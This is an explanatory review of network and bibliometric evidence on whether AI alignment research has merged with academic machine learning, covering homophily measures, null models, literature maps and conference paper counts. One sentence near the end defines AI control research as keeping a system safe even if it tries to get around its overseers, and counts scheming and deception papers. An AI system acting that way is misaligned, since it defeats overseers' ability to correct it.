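# Citation and co-authorship evidence on whether alignment research and academic machine learning have merged

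## What merging would mean and how networks measure it

Alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend and on preventing severe harm from advanced systems. "AI safety" is a broader term that covers much of the same work, and writers define its scope differently. Academic machine learning is a far larger field, centred on universities and peer-reviewed conferences, that includes natural language processing (NLP) and reinforcement learning. For years the two had separate institutions. After 2022, AI safety papers became common at the academic conferences, which raises the question of whether the two groups of researchers now form one community.

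Alignment research grew up largely outside universities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on the risk that a superhuman AI would wipe out humanity, and to effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing such risks as a moral priority. Much of the early discussion took place on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which don't require peer review. Nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Redwood Research employ some alignment researchers. Fellowships, of which MATS is probably the best known, pair newcomers with experienced mentors for some months. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have their own alignment teams.

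Academic machine learning researchers publish mostly at peer-reviewed conferences. The main general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and the main NLP conferences are ACL and EMNLP. Doctoral students need papers there to get jobs, and professors need them to keep their groups funded. Academic machine learning and alignment research have always overlapped, since many alignment researchers have doctorates in machine learning and the company labs also publish at conferences.

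The dividing point here is 2022 because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year. OpenAI had tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. Alignment researchers had helped to develop the method, and ChatGPT made its results visible to NLP departments worldwide. The choice of year is a convention, though. No known study compares the same network of alignment and academic researchers before and after 2022, so the evidence on what changed is indirect.

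### Four senses of merging

Two research communities could merge in the sense that their members write papers together, cite each other, publish in the same venues, or study the same topics. Each of these can happen without the others, though people tend to treat them as the same.

Two research communities can share any one of a topic, citations, a venue or authors without sharing the others. Suppose an alignment nonprofit and a university NLP group both study why chatbots agree with users who are wrong. The nonprofit posts its results on the Alignment Forum, the university group publishes at ACL, and neither has heard of the other. They share only a topic. Now suppose the nonprofit works on reward hacking (systems that score well by exploiting flaws in their objective) and the university group works on machine translation. If the translation researchers borrow a training trick from one of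 the nonprofit's posts and cite it, a citation links the groups, but they share no topic, venue or author. If both groups present at NeurIPS in the same week but cite none of the same work, they share only a venue. If a statistician from the university spends a summer on the reward-hacking experiments and then returns to translation, the resulting forum post is joint work, but it cites only alignment research and only alignment researchers read it.

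Real fields can also merge in one sense but not another. The title of *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) names two of these senses. The study compares neuroscience papers that use AI with those that do not, using data on the fields they cited and the fields that cited them between 1970 and 2019. On a smaller scale, the physicist Mark Newman traced the chain of co-authors between Duncan Watts and László Barabási in *Who is the best connected scientist?* Both men studied social networks and knew each other and each other's work well. But they had no joint paper, and the shortest chain between them ran partly through a paper on spin glasses, a subject in the physics of magnets.

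Analysts can study venues by counting the safety papers at a conference and looking up who wrote them. They study topics by comparing the words in papers. Studying co-authorship and citation requires networks, and most of the technical vocabulary describes those networks.

### From a list of papers to a network

A co-authorship network is a graph whose nodes are authors and whose edges, or ties, join people who wrote a paper together. Newman built his from databases of papers in physics, biomedicine and computer science. A program goes through the papers, adding a node for each new name and a tie between every pair of authors on each paper. A paper with c authors therefore gives c(c−1)/2 ties, or one tie for two authors and fifteen for six.

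The hard part is telling authors apart. Newman built each network twice, first treating everyone with the same surname and first initial as one person, then requiring all initials to match. In MEDLINE, the biomedical database, the first rule gave 1,090,584 authors and the second gave 1,520,251. One "T. Suzuki" appeared to have published 1,697 papers in five years, about one a day, and was almost certainly several people. Such mistakes are especially harmful in a study of two communities, because counting two people with the same name, one in each community, as one person creates a false link between the communities.

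Co-authors do not always know each other. In Newman's database of high-energy physics, where experimental papers can have hundreds of authors, the average scientist had 173 collaborators over five years, and Newman doubted that anyone could know that many colleagues well. The same doubt applies to a company's report on a new AI model with a very long author list.

In a citation network, each paper is a node with a directed edge to every work it cites. Direction matters because one community can cite another without being cited in return. The five invented papers below are enough to build both kinds of network.

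| Paper | Year | Authors | Papers it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 2021 | Ana, Ben, Cleo | none on the list |
| P2 | 2022 | Cleo, Dev | P1 |
| P3 | 2023 | Eva, Finn, Gita | none on the list |
| P4 | 2024 | Dev, Eva | P1, P3 |
| P5 | 2025 | Hugo | P1, P2, P3 |

Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev are alignment researchers, and Eva, Finn, Gita and Hugo are academics. The co-authorship network has eight people and eight ties: three from P1, three from P3, and one each from P2 and P4. Hugo wrote alone and has no ties.

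Homophily is the share of ties that join two members of the same group. Here, seven of the eight ties join members of the same group, all except the one between Dev and Eva, so homophily is 87.5%. Network scientists also use the term "assortative mixing", which means the same thing for our purposes.

The shortest path between two people is the smallest number of ties that connects them. The shortest path from Ana to Finn is four ties, through Cleo, Dev and Eva, and no path leads to Hugo.

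The giant component is the largest set of nodes that can all reach one another. In the invented network it contains seven of the eight people. In most of Newman's databases it contained 80 to 90% of authors, but in computer science it contained only 57%. He thought this was partly because only about 160 institutions contributed papers to that database. A large giant component is weak evidence of merging, because a single paper can connect two otherwise separate groups. Without P4, the invented network's giant component splits into four alignment researchers and three academics.

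Betweenness centrality measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. To calculate it, take the fraction of shortest paths between each pair of other nodes that pass through the node, and add up the fractions. Every path from Ana, Ben or Cleo to Eva, Finn or Gita goes through Dev, which makes nine pairs, so his betweenness is 9. Cleo and Eva have 8 each, and everyone else has 0. Dev has only two ties, the same number as Ana, whose betweenness is 0. Studies of divided communities therefore look at betweenness as well as the number of collaborators, to find the people whose departure would cut the two sides off from each other.

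No chain of co-authorship connects Hugo to the other seven people, but his paper has the most outgoing citations in the citation network. Two of these are cross-citations, from his academic paper to the alignment papers P1 and P2. A citation may be praise, a borrowed tool or a rebuttal, and the graph does not distinguish them. P4 has an author from each side, so it belongs to neither community, and any study has to decide how to treat such papers.

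Lopsided citation also occurs in real data. *MAIR* (2021) includes a citation graph of 525 papers on explainable AI, the study of how to make a model's decisions understandable. The giant component held 505 of them, about 96%, but papers from industry were almost three times less likely to cite papers from academia than academic papers were to cite industry ones. Judged by the direction of its citations, this literature was a good deal less unified than the size of its giant component suggests.

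### How many ties chance would give

Whether the homophily of 87.5% indicates strong separation depends on the sizes of the groups, because some ties would fall inside a group even if people chose co-authors at random.

If two groups make up shares p and q of a network, with p + q = 1, and ties form at random, both ends of a tie fall in the first group with probability p² and in the second with probability q². The expected share of ties inside a group is therefore p² + q², which is 50% for two equal groups (0.25 + 0.25) and 82% for a 90/10 split (0.81 + 0.01). If 82% of collaborations were internal, that would indicate heavy segregation between equal groups, but it is what chance alone would produce with a 90/10 split.

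If 1,000 ties form at random in the 90/10 case, on average 810 join two members of the majority, 10 join two members of the minority and 180 join a member of each. So 180 of the 190 ties that involve the minority, or 95%, lead outside it. The small group has merged almost completely into the large one, but homophily is still 82% because 820 of the 1,000 ties are within a group.

Alignment research is a small group in this sense. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and after filtering they classed 2,874 (2.8%) as purely about safety. Their category is broader than alignment research, but even with shares of 2.8% and 97.2%, about 95% of random ties among all those papers would connect two papers in the same group.

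*Mixing patterns in networks* (Newman) defines the shares in the formula as shares of tie ends, which can differ from shares of people. If a group with 10% of the people works in big teams and so holds 20% of the tie ends, the share of ties expected within groups by chance is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%, rather than the 82% given by shares of people.

*Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) distinguishes baseline homophily, which comes from group sizes alone, from choice homophily, the preference for one's own group that remains after accounting for those sizes. Whether two fields have merged is mostly a question about choice homophily, though a researcher in a small field who happens to meet mainly outsiders is also, in a way, part of a merger.

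The observed-to-expected ratio puts the comparison into a single number. It is the measured number of ties between the groups divided by the number that chance would give for groups of that size. Zero means that no ties cross, and 1 means that they cross as often as under random mixing. The same 82% homophily, which leaves 18% of ties crossing, gives quite different ratios:

| Split of tie ends | Internal ties by chance | Cross-group ties by chance | Observed-to-expected ratio |
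|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 0.36 |
| 70/30 | 58% | 42% | 0.43 |
| 90/10 | 82% | 18% | 1.00 |

Some studies instead divide internal ties by their expected number, but that ratio is hard to compare across cases. For two completely separate groups, it is 2 if the groups are equal in size but only 1.22 if they are split 90/10. The cross-group ratio is 0 in both cases. Subtracting the cross-group ratio from 1 gives Newman's assortativity coefficient, which is 0 for random mixing and 1 when no tie crosses between groups. In the invented network, alignment researchers hold 9 of the 16 tie ends, so random mixing would put 50.8% of ties inside a group. The cross-group ratio is 0.25 and the coefficient is 0.75.

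Analysts can divide other quantities by their chance values in the same way. Roytburg and Miller found that in 16.9% of pairs of one AI safety author and one AI ethics author, the two could reach each other within five ties. A randomly labelled network of the same structure would give 21.5%, so the ratio is 0.79. This measures how connected safety research is to ethics research, and is only indirect evidence of how connected alignment is to academic machine learning.

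Closely related fields usually have ratios well below 1. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) applies a ratio of this kind to citations among five parts of AI research from 2000 to 2024. Only the ratio for computer vision papers citing machine learning exceeded the random baseline, at 1.1. Machine learning papers cited every other subfield at ratios of 0.3 or less. These subfields share methods, and often conferences and employers. If alignment research had a citation ratio of 0.3 with academic machine learning, it would look like an ordinary subfield. Requiring a ratio of 1 before counting the two as merged would set a standard that neighbouring parts of AI research rarely meet. Changes in the ratio over time are also informative if the analyst recalculates the chance figure every year, since it changes whenever one group grows.

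### Null models

The formula p² + q² works for counting ties, but path lengths and betweenness have no such simple formula. Even for ties, analysts need to know how far a result could stray from the average by chance. They therefore use null models, which are randomised versions of the network in which group membership does not matter. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) describes an early example from the 1930s. Jacob Moreno and Helen Jennings asked 26 girls at a New York training school to name three preferred dining partners, then compared the answers with seven charts they had drawn up at random.

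The modern procedure differs mainly in the number of charts. *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis* (Farine, 2017) describes four steps: build the network, calculate the measure, randomise, and calculate the measure again. The analyst repeats the last two steps at least a thousand times and counts how many random versions are as extreme as the real one. The two usual ways of randomising differ in what they hold fixed.

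Shuffling labels keeps every tie in place and reassigns the group labels at random. In the invented network we can check every arrangement, since there are only 70 ways to give four of eight people the alignment label. On average, 3.4 of the eight ties fall inside a group. This is 43%, a little under the 50.8% from the formula, because nobody can be their own co-author, a correction that vanishes in large networks. Seven ties fall inside a group in 4 of the 70 arrangements, and all eight do in none. A homophily of 87.5% would therefore occur by chance about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, so with only eight people even a split that looks obvious could arise by chance.

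Rewiring keeps each person's label and number of ties but changes whom the ties lead to. The basic step in *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026) is to pick two ties, say Ana–Ben and Eva–Finn, and exchange their ends to make Ana–Finn and Eva–Ben, unless that would join someone to themselves or duplicate a tie. This swap reduces the number of internal ties from seven to five. After many swaps, little of the original pattern remains except each person's number of ties. Hugo, who has no ties, stays alone in every version.

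A label shuffle therefore tests whether group membership is related to people's places in the network. Rewiring tests whether the separation goes beyond what follows from differences in how many collaborators people have. Roytburg and Miller ran both tests, with 1,000 randomised versions for each.

The rewiring test has a particular problem with co-authorship data. Chodrow (2019), in *Configuration Models of Random Hypergraphs*, points out that rewiring pairwise ties compares the real network with one in which every paper has exactly two authors. In his example, nine authors and three papers produce 17 ties, so the comparison is with 17 two-author papers. If six alignment researchers write one paper together, that single decision adds 15 internal ties, and a null model that rewires them one at a time will make the separation look more certain than it is. Chodrow instead shuffles authors among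 the papers, keeping the size of each team and the number of papers each person wrote.

The choice of null model can reverse a conclusion, so a low p-value is hard to interpret without knowing which null model was used. Fosdick and colleagues took a network of 9,072 researchers in computational geometry and asked whether people with many collaborators tend to work with each other. The tendency was far stronger than chance under four common null models. It was much weaker under the one they argue fits repeated collaborations, and under another variant the network appeared to show a slight tendency in the opposite direction.

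Neither method can make up for ties missing from the data. Farine simulated animal groups in which females had stronger bonds than males, then deleted a fifth of the observations of females, as if observers had missed them. The difference disappeared from the network, and shuffling the labels did not detect it (P = 0.85). Shuffling the raw observations before building the network did (P < 0.01). Conference proceedings contain no forum posts and leave out many company reports, so a co-authorship network built from them lacks some of the ties of alignment researchers in particular, and shuffling its labels would not restore them.

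## The alignment and academic literatures before 2022

Many alignment researchers did not submit their work to conferences before ChatGPT, so a map of the field has to start from the places where they did publish. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, 1,326 articles from blogs and personal websites, 582 wiki entries and 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, along with books, reports and newsletter summaries. They also collected 707 papers from arXiv, where researchers post papers before or instead of peer review. For comparison, they added 1,679 AI papers that the 707 cite and 1,000 papers on quantum physics. They copied the forum posts in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

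### Alignment research on the forum and on arXiv

Kirchner and colleagues chose the 707 papers by hand, starting from the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which Riedel and Deibel published in 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. One of Riedel and Deibel's criteria was that the research be motivated by the safety of such systems. They aimed at complete coverage only for organisations with a significant safety focus, which gave about 360 items for 2016 to 2020. A reader suggested adding papers by Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley who worked on robustness. One compiler added them provisionally but thought them "very borderline", because such work would probably go on even without research motivated by transformative AI safety. In the collection that Kirchner and colleagues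 built two years later, Hendrycks is the second most prolific author in one of the main groups of papers. The size of any gap between the alignment and academic literatures therefore depends on how a list's compilers classify researchers like him.

To compare the texts, Kirchner and colleagues used SPECTER, a language model that turns a document's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that documents on similar subjects get similar lists. Forum posts often have no abstract, so they used the first two to five paragraphs instead. They sorted the posts and arXiv papers with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups by assigning each point to the group whose centre is nearest. They chose five groups and named them by looking at each group's most prolific authors and most common words.

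| Group | Subject | Articles | Most prolific authors (articles) | Usual outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 | Sergey Levine (55), Pieter Abbeel (34), Anca Dragan (29) | arXiv |
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | Stuart Armstrong (154), Scott Garrabrant (95), Abram Demski (94) | Alignment Forum |
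| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt (20), Dan Hendrycks (17), Evan Hubinger (14) | arXiv |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo (21), Allan Dafoe (19), Gordon Worley (11) | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | Understanding and learning human preferences | 670 | Stuart Armstrong (54), Steven Byrnes (32), Paul Christiano (29) | Alignment Forum |

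The group sizes add up to 3,201, but the two sources contain only 2,845 articles, so the sizes are a rough guide to proportions. K-means returns as many groups as the analyst asks for, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of five was partly subjective.

SPECTER did not receive the authors' names, yet different people dominate different groups. Levine, Abbeel, Dragan and Stuart Russell, who appear in the same group, are all Berkeley professors. The first three work on robotics and reinforcement learning, and Russell works on AI more broadly. The most prolific authors in alignment foundations wrote mainly for the Alignment Forum, and few academics would have known their names. So the alignment literature of early 2022 already contained a block of academic reinforcement learning and a larger block of theory with hardly any academic presence. The counts don't show how the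 academic block got there. The professors may have taken an interest in alignment, or alignment researchers may have put ordinary robotics papers on their reading lists because they found them useful.

Forum posts and arXiv papers tended to occupy different regions of the map, with a gradual transition between them. Some of that distance may come from style, since the model compared the opening paragraphs of posts with formal abstracts. The typical forum post had one to four authors, while some arXiv papers had more than 60. Forum author counts were low partly because the forum did not let all users list several authors until 2019. With so many single-author posts, even a co-authorship network that included the forum would make many of the forum's busiest writers look isolated.

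In the first count, output on the forum kept rising after 2019 while alignment papers on arXiv appeared to drop sharply, but the drop was an error in the data. The bibliography dated from 2020, and the papers that Kirchner and colleagues had added by hand did not make up for the later publications it lacked. The apparent drop is therefore not evidence that alignment researchers were abandoning the academic format just before academics became interested in them.

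To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier on the SPECTER lists to tell the 707 alignment papers from the 1,679 papers those cite. They trained it on 80% of the papers and tested it on the rest, where its AUC was 0.75. Given one random paper of each kind, it would score the alignment paper higher three times out of four, compared with half the time by guessing. They then scored every paper in arXiv's AI section and added the 4,621 that scored above 75%, over six times the original number. With these included, output on arXiv rose as fast as on the forum.

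The fall disappears after the correction, but the new growth rate is less certain. A classifier with this error rate will let in some ordinary AI papers, and more of them each year as the AI section grows. The classifier rejected quantum physics papers reliably but, judging by its AUC, had real trouble separating alignment papers from the academic papers they cite, which suggests that the two were close in subject.

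The comparison set shows that the 707 alignment papers cited at least 1,679 different AI papers on arXiv that weren't on the alignment list, so alignment researchers who wrote for arXiv were reading academic machine learning well before 2022. Kirchner and colleagues did not count how often academic papers cited alignment papers. They also report the number of distinct papers cited, not the number of citations, so nobody can calculate an observed-to-expected ratio from their figures.

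### Safety topics on a map of citations

In February 2022, Toner and Acharya (2022) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They looked for safety research on CSET's Map of Science, which groups the world's research papers into clusters by their citations alone.

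*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney et al., 2021) describes how CSET built the map. CSET took 55 million papers with at least one citation and one reference, and linked them by 1.4 billion citations. An algorithm then searched for groups with more internal links than random assignment would give. CSET removed groups of fewer than 50 papers and assigned the leftover papers to whichever cluster they shared the most links with. This left about 127,000 clusters holding 105 million papers. The idea goes back to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought that one should identify research communities by tracing which claims build on which, instead of by starting from the researchers.

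Such clusters are much narrower than fields. Rahkovsky and colleagues tested them on review articles, which usually cover a single topic, and found that on average only 24% of a review's references fell in the same cluster as the review. Papers in different clusters can therefore be closely related, so a separate safety cluster is weak evidence that its authors were isolated.

Toner and Acharya chose three areas: robustness (making systems work under unusual or hostile conditions), interpretability (understanding how models work inside) and reward learning. They drew up keywords for each area and found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers used one of the keywords and at least half were about AI. After reading the titles of 20 to 30 prominent papers per cluster, they kept 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each and dropped every cluster in which fewer than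 40% of papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters with 15,197 papers remained.

Robustness was the largest area, with 6,154 papers in three clusters. Almost all papers in the biggest cluster were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. The three clusters had almost no papers before 2014 and grew rapidly from about 2017. Interpretability had 5,004 papers in two clusters and also grew quickly in the late 2010s. Toner and Acharya left out a cluster of 548 NLP papers, some of them on how neural networks represent language, because only about 16% seemed relevant, though they considered that estimate especially tentative. The United States led in all three areas. China's robustness research had grown fast, and the European Union was a close second in interpretability, perhaps because its privacy law had raised the prospect of a legal right to an explanation.

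The most-cited papers in the robustness cluster were the two that introduced adversarial examples, and the most-cited in the interpretability cluster was a 2014 paper on visualising image classifiers. All three came out of mainstream deep learning. Both clusters were safety research by topic, but these papers did not draw on work from LessWrong or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### Reward learning before language models

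The three reward learning clusters are the closest early evidence on how alignment research related to academic reinforcement learning. In reward learning, a system learns what its objective should be, often from people, instead of starting with a fixed one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one form of it. Alignment researchers care about reward learning because a powerful system with a badly specified objective could do great harm.

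Toner and Acharya found that all three clusters, with 4,039 papers, belonged to the study of human-robot interaction. The most-cited work was a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations. The next two were papers by Abbeel and Andrew Ng (2004) and by Ng and Russell (2000) on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers from observed behaviour what reward would explain it. The number of publications rose more steadily than in the other two areas, with more papers in the early 2010s.

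Toner and Acharya thought reward learning was an awkward fit for the label "AI safety". They knew of researchers who worked on it out of concern about badly specified goals, but much of the work seemed to have other motives, such as making robots more responsive to their users. They included learning from demonstrations only as a borderline case. Their estimates of how many papers were relevant are also unreliable. For a cluster of 1,352 papers, they give 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix, a difference well outside their stated margin of 10 points. Depending on which figures we use, the three clusters held about 2,900 or 2,500 relevant papers.

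The clusters are therefore good evidence of a shared topic but poor evidence of a shared community. Roboticists were studying how machines learn what people want years before most alignment research existed. Abbeel and Russell connect the two maps, since each is a leading author both in these clusters and in the agent alignment group in Kirchner and colleagues' map, but this connection consists of a few people at one university.

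The selection method also hides the contact between the two literatures that would matter most, because requiring clusters to be at least 40% relevant favours work that stood apart. Toner and Acharya warn that reward learning papers that use deep reinforcement learning may sit in a general deep reinforcement learning cluster, which they would not have counted as safety research. An alignment paper that reinforcement learning academics had taken up and cited widely would probably have landed in such a cluster.

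### The cluster that held alignment's own books

Another cluster failed Toner and Acharya's test because fewer than half of its papers were about AI as such. It had 1,268 papers on the future and risks of AI, of which they judged 41% relevant to safety. Its most-cited work was *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil's popular book predicting that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence within decades. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one of the founding texts of alignment research, was third.

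*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, was second. They were AI researchers who wanted to bring alignment into machine learning by turning philosophical worries about AI into technical problems that other AI researchers could work on. Yet the paper's citations tied it more closely to Kurzweil's and Bostrom's books on superintelligence than to the papers on adversarial examples or robot learning. This is probably the clearest sign of separation between the two literatures in any of the early maps.

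This evidence is limited because the algorithm assigns each paper to a single cluster, which hides the paper's ties to other clusters. The clusters are also based on citations up to 2020, so they don't reflect later citations by researchers in reinforcement learning or NLP.

### Safety's share of AI research

The eight safety clusters contained less than 1% of the 1.9 million papers in clusters that were mostly about AI. Other counts differ, mainly because they use different definitions of safety.

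Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases of academic literature for papers from 1985 to 2019, adjusting their keywords until about 90% of a sample of results was relevant. They found strong growth since 2015, with interpretability contributing most, but very few papers on reward hacking or interruptibility (whether people can safely switch a system off). The journals with the most technical safety papers were *Expert Systems with Applications*, *IEEE Access* and *Neurocomputing*, which alignment researchers seldom used. The search for value alignment also required the word "ethics", so it would have missed many technical papers. Juric and colleagues noted that much interesting work appeared only as preprints or on blogs, which "makes idea sharing harder and reinventing more likely". That would be a drawback of having separate literatures, but they did not look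 for examples.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, has since published larger counts. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) counts about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of AI research, and reports 315% growth over the period. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, again about 2%. The share was stable because AI research as a whole was growing too. Safety's share seems to double between the CSET brief and the ETO reports, but most of the difference is probably due to how they define safety research.

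ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions in the real world with minimal harmful side effects. Its *How we define AI safety* includes robustness, explainability, bias and alignment. It normally excludes research agendas, and papers whose main contribution is to reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. Many of the best-known alignment documents are of these kinds, and *Concrete Problems* might well not qualify. ETO's *AI safety* page, which covers 2019 to 2024, ranks IBM and the engineering firm Robert Bosch among the top ten companies by number of articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

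The counts are also uncertain. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand, and other researchers who relabelled 256 of them agreed with the original labels 75% of the time. A classifier trained with the help of those labels had a precision of 73% and a recall of 80%, so about a quarter of the articles it flagged were not safety research, and it missed a fifth of those that were. ETO tested it on a set deliberately stocked with likely safety articles. In the full corpus, where safety articles are rare, the share of flagged articles that are not safety research is probably higher.

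None of this measures how often academics cited alignment research before 2022, or how often the two groups wrote papers together. CSET had the data to measure the citations. Rahkovsky and colleagues measured the strength of the link from one cluster to another as the citations between them divided by all the first cluster's citations to and from other clusters. Toner and Acharya could have reported this number for the futures cluster and the reward learning clusters, but they didn't. Repeating the analysis now would not give a clean comparison, because CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021 and the clusters in the brief no longer exist in their old form. ETO's *Documentation* for the current map describes nearly 92,000 clusters based on similarity of text as well as citations, so an alignment paper could move next to academic papers just because it uses the same words.

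## Safety papers at the main machine learning conferences, and who writes them

In 2019 the three main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, together accepted nine papers on AI safety. In 2026 ICML and ICLR alone accepted 999. Both numbers come from the AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset whose compilers described it in a LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026). Unlike the early maps of the field, the Tracker covers years before and after ChatGPT's release. It provides evidence on two of the four senses of merging, shared topics and shared venues, and some information about who wrote the papers, but it contains no citations or co-authorship ties.

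### Counting the papers

The compilers collected all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: "AI safety (frontier & misalignment)", truthfulness and reliability (which includes explainable AI), ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. Given the name of the first class, work on the reliability of narrower systems should fall into the second.

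| Year | On safety | All accepted | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |
| All years | 2,328 | 55,794 | 4.2% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold, but the conferences grew more than fourfold, so safety papers' share of all papers rose 25-fold. About 95% of the safety papers date from 2023 or later. The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled. Authors wrote much of the 2023 work before ChatGPT's release or within a few months of it, so 2024 is the first year in which ChatGPT could have influenced most papers. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having caused the rise but doesn't prove it.

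A second count covers more venues. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) tested whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people, and concluded that it does not. They classified 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by four machine learning conferences (the Tracker's three and AAAI), three NLP conferences and three ethics conferences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sorted the papers into four classes, choosing ethics or safety when unsure, which gave 3,172 candidates for safety. A related model then reread each candidate and rated how central safety was to it. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which safety was only a side note and kept 2,182. The yearly count rose from 34 papers (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025.

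The two series both give 1.5% for 2023, and for 2025 they give 6.1% and 6.4%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent counts, because the two share most of their definitions and probably many of their mistakes. Both teams used DeepSeek Flash models that saw only titles and abstracts. Their four classes have almost the same names, and Silva and Oduro's 19 safety subdomains include all 17 of the Tracker's. Three-fifths of Silva and Oduro's papers also come from the Tracker's three conferences.

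The totals of accepted papers are more reliable. For the three conferences that both datasets cover, the totals are identical in 2020, 2022 and 2023, but the Tracker has 298 more papers in 2021. ICLR (2026) reports 3,704 accepted papers for 2025, and Silva and Oduro collected 3,703.

Silva and Oduro also checked their labels with a model from a different family, Gemma 4. The two models agreed for 98% of papers on whether to keep a paper as a candidate for safety or ethics. On whether the concern was more than a side note, they agreed for 85%, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.46 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One of the two researchers then read the abstracts on which the models disagreed. Of the 30 papers in dispute as candidates, she would have dropped 18 that the study had kept, and she would not have kept any that it had dropped. Nobody checked for papers that both models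 had misjudged in the same way.

Silva and Oduro report that 97.1% of safety papers appeared at seven machine learning and NLP venues, but this figure is a result of which conferences they collected. Those venues published 97.5% of all the papers in the corpus. If safety papers had been spread across venues in the same proportions as all papers, about 54 of the 2,182 would have appeared at the three ethics venues, and 63 did. The evidence that safety research has moved into the academic mainstream is the rising share of safety papers within the machine learning and NLP venues.

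### What the safety papers are about

| Subdomain | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |

Alignment training means shaping a model's behaviour during training, for example with RLHF. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures, and scalable oversight means supervising systems whose work people struggle to check. The two counts differ in whether attack papers are classed under robustness or red-teaming, but robustness and red-teaming together make up 25% of the safety papers in each count.

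The subjects most particular to alignment research are rare at these conferences. Control, which aims to keep a system safe even if it is trying to get around its overseers, has nine papers in the Tracker and two in Silva and Oduro. Scheming and deception have 34 and 14. Together with evaluations of dangerous capabilities and work on biological risk, these subjects make up 4.3% of safety papers in the Tracker and 1.3% in Silva and Oduro. About half of safety papers are on interpretability or alignment training, which academics already had their own reasons to study.

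Many control and scheming papers may exist outside the main conferences. The Tracker's compilers warn that much safety research appears in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, and that their data show how safety integrates into wider AI research rather than the state of the safety field as a whole.

### Links to safety organisations

To find out who was behind the safety papers, the compilers listed safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, and used a program to search for those names on each paper's first page and in its acknowledgements. A language model then classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a mere mention, and picked one primary organisation for the paper, the one that seemed to have led the work. A company counted as primary only if its own authors led the paper, so one Google DeepMind co-author among university authors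 was not enough. A fellowship such as MATS counted as the host organisation even if it appeared only in the acknowledgements.

About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with a retrievable text (26%) had a verified link to an organisation or funder on the list. MATS was the primary organisation for 48, Mila for 46 and Google DeepMind for 42. Google DeepMind was an affiliation, primary or not, on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Google DeepMind's researchers therefore contributed to about 65 papers that someone else led, which the compilers attribute to co-authoring and mentoring. This is the Tracker's only evidence of joint work across organisations, and it doesn't show whether the partner was at a university or another safety group.

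A paper can be linked to the list without having an alignment researcher among its authors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much AI safety research, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and a university group with one of its grants counts as linked even if nobody in the group has ever worked at a safety organisation. Mila is itself an academic institute in Montreal, and the compilers acknowledge that their classifier credited it too generously. However, they also estimate that the search missed about 10% of affiliations.

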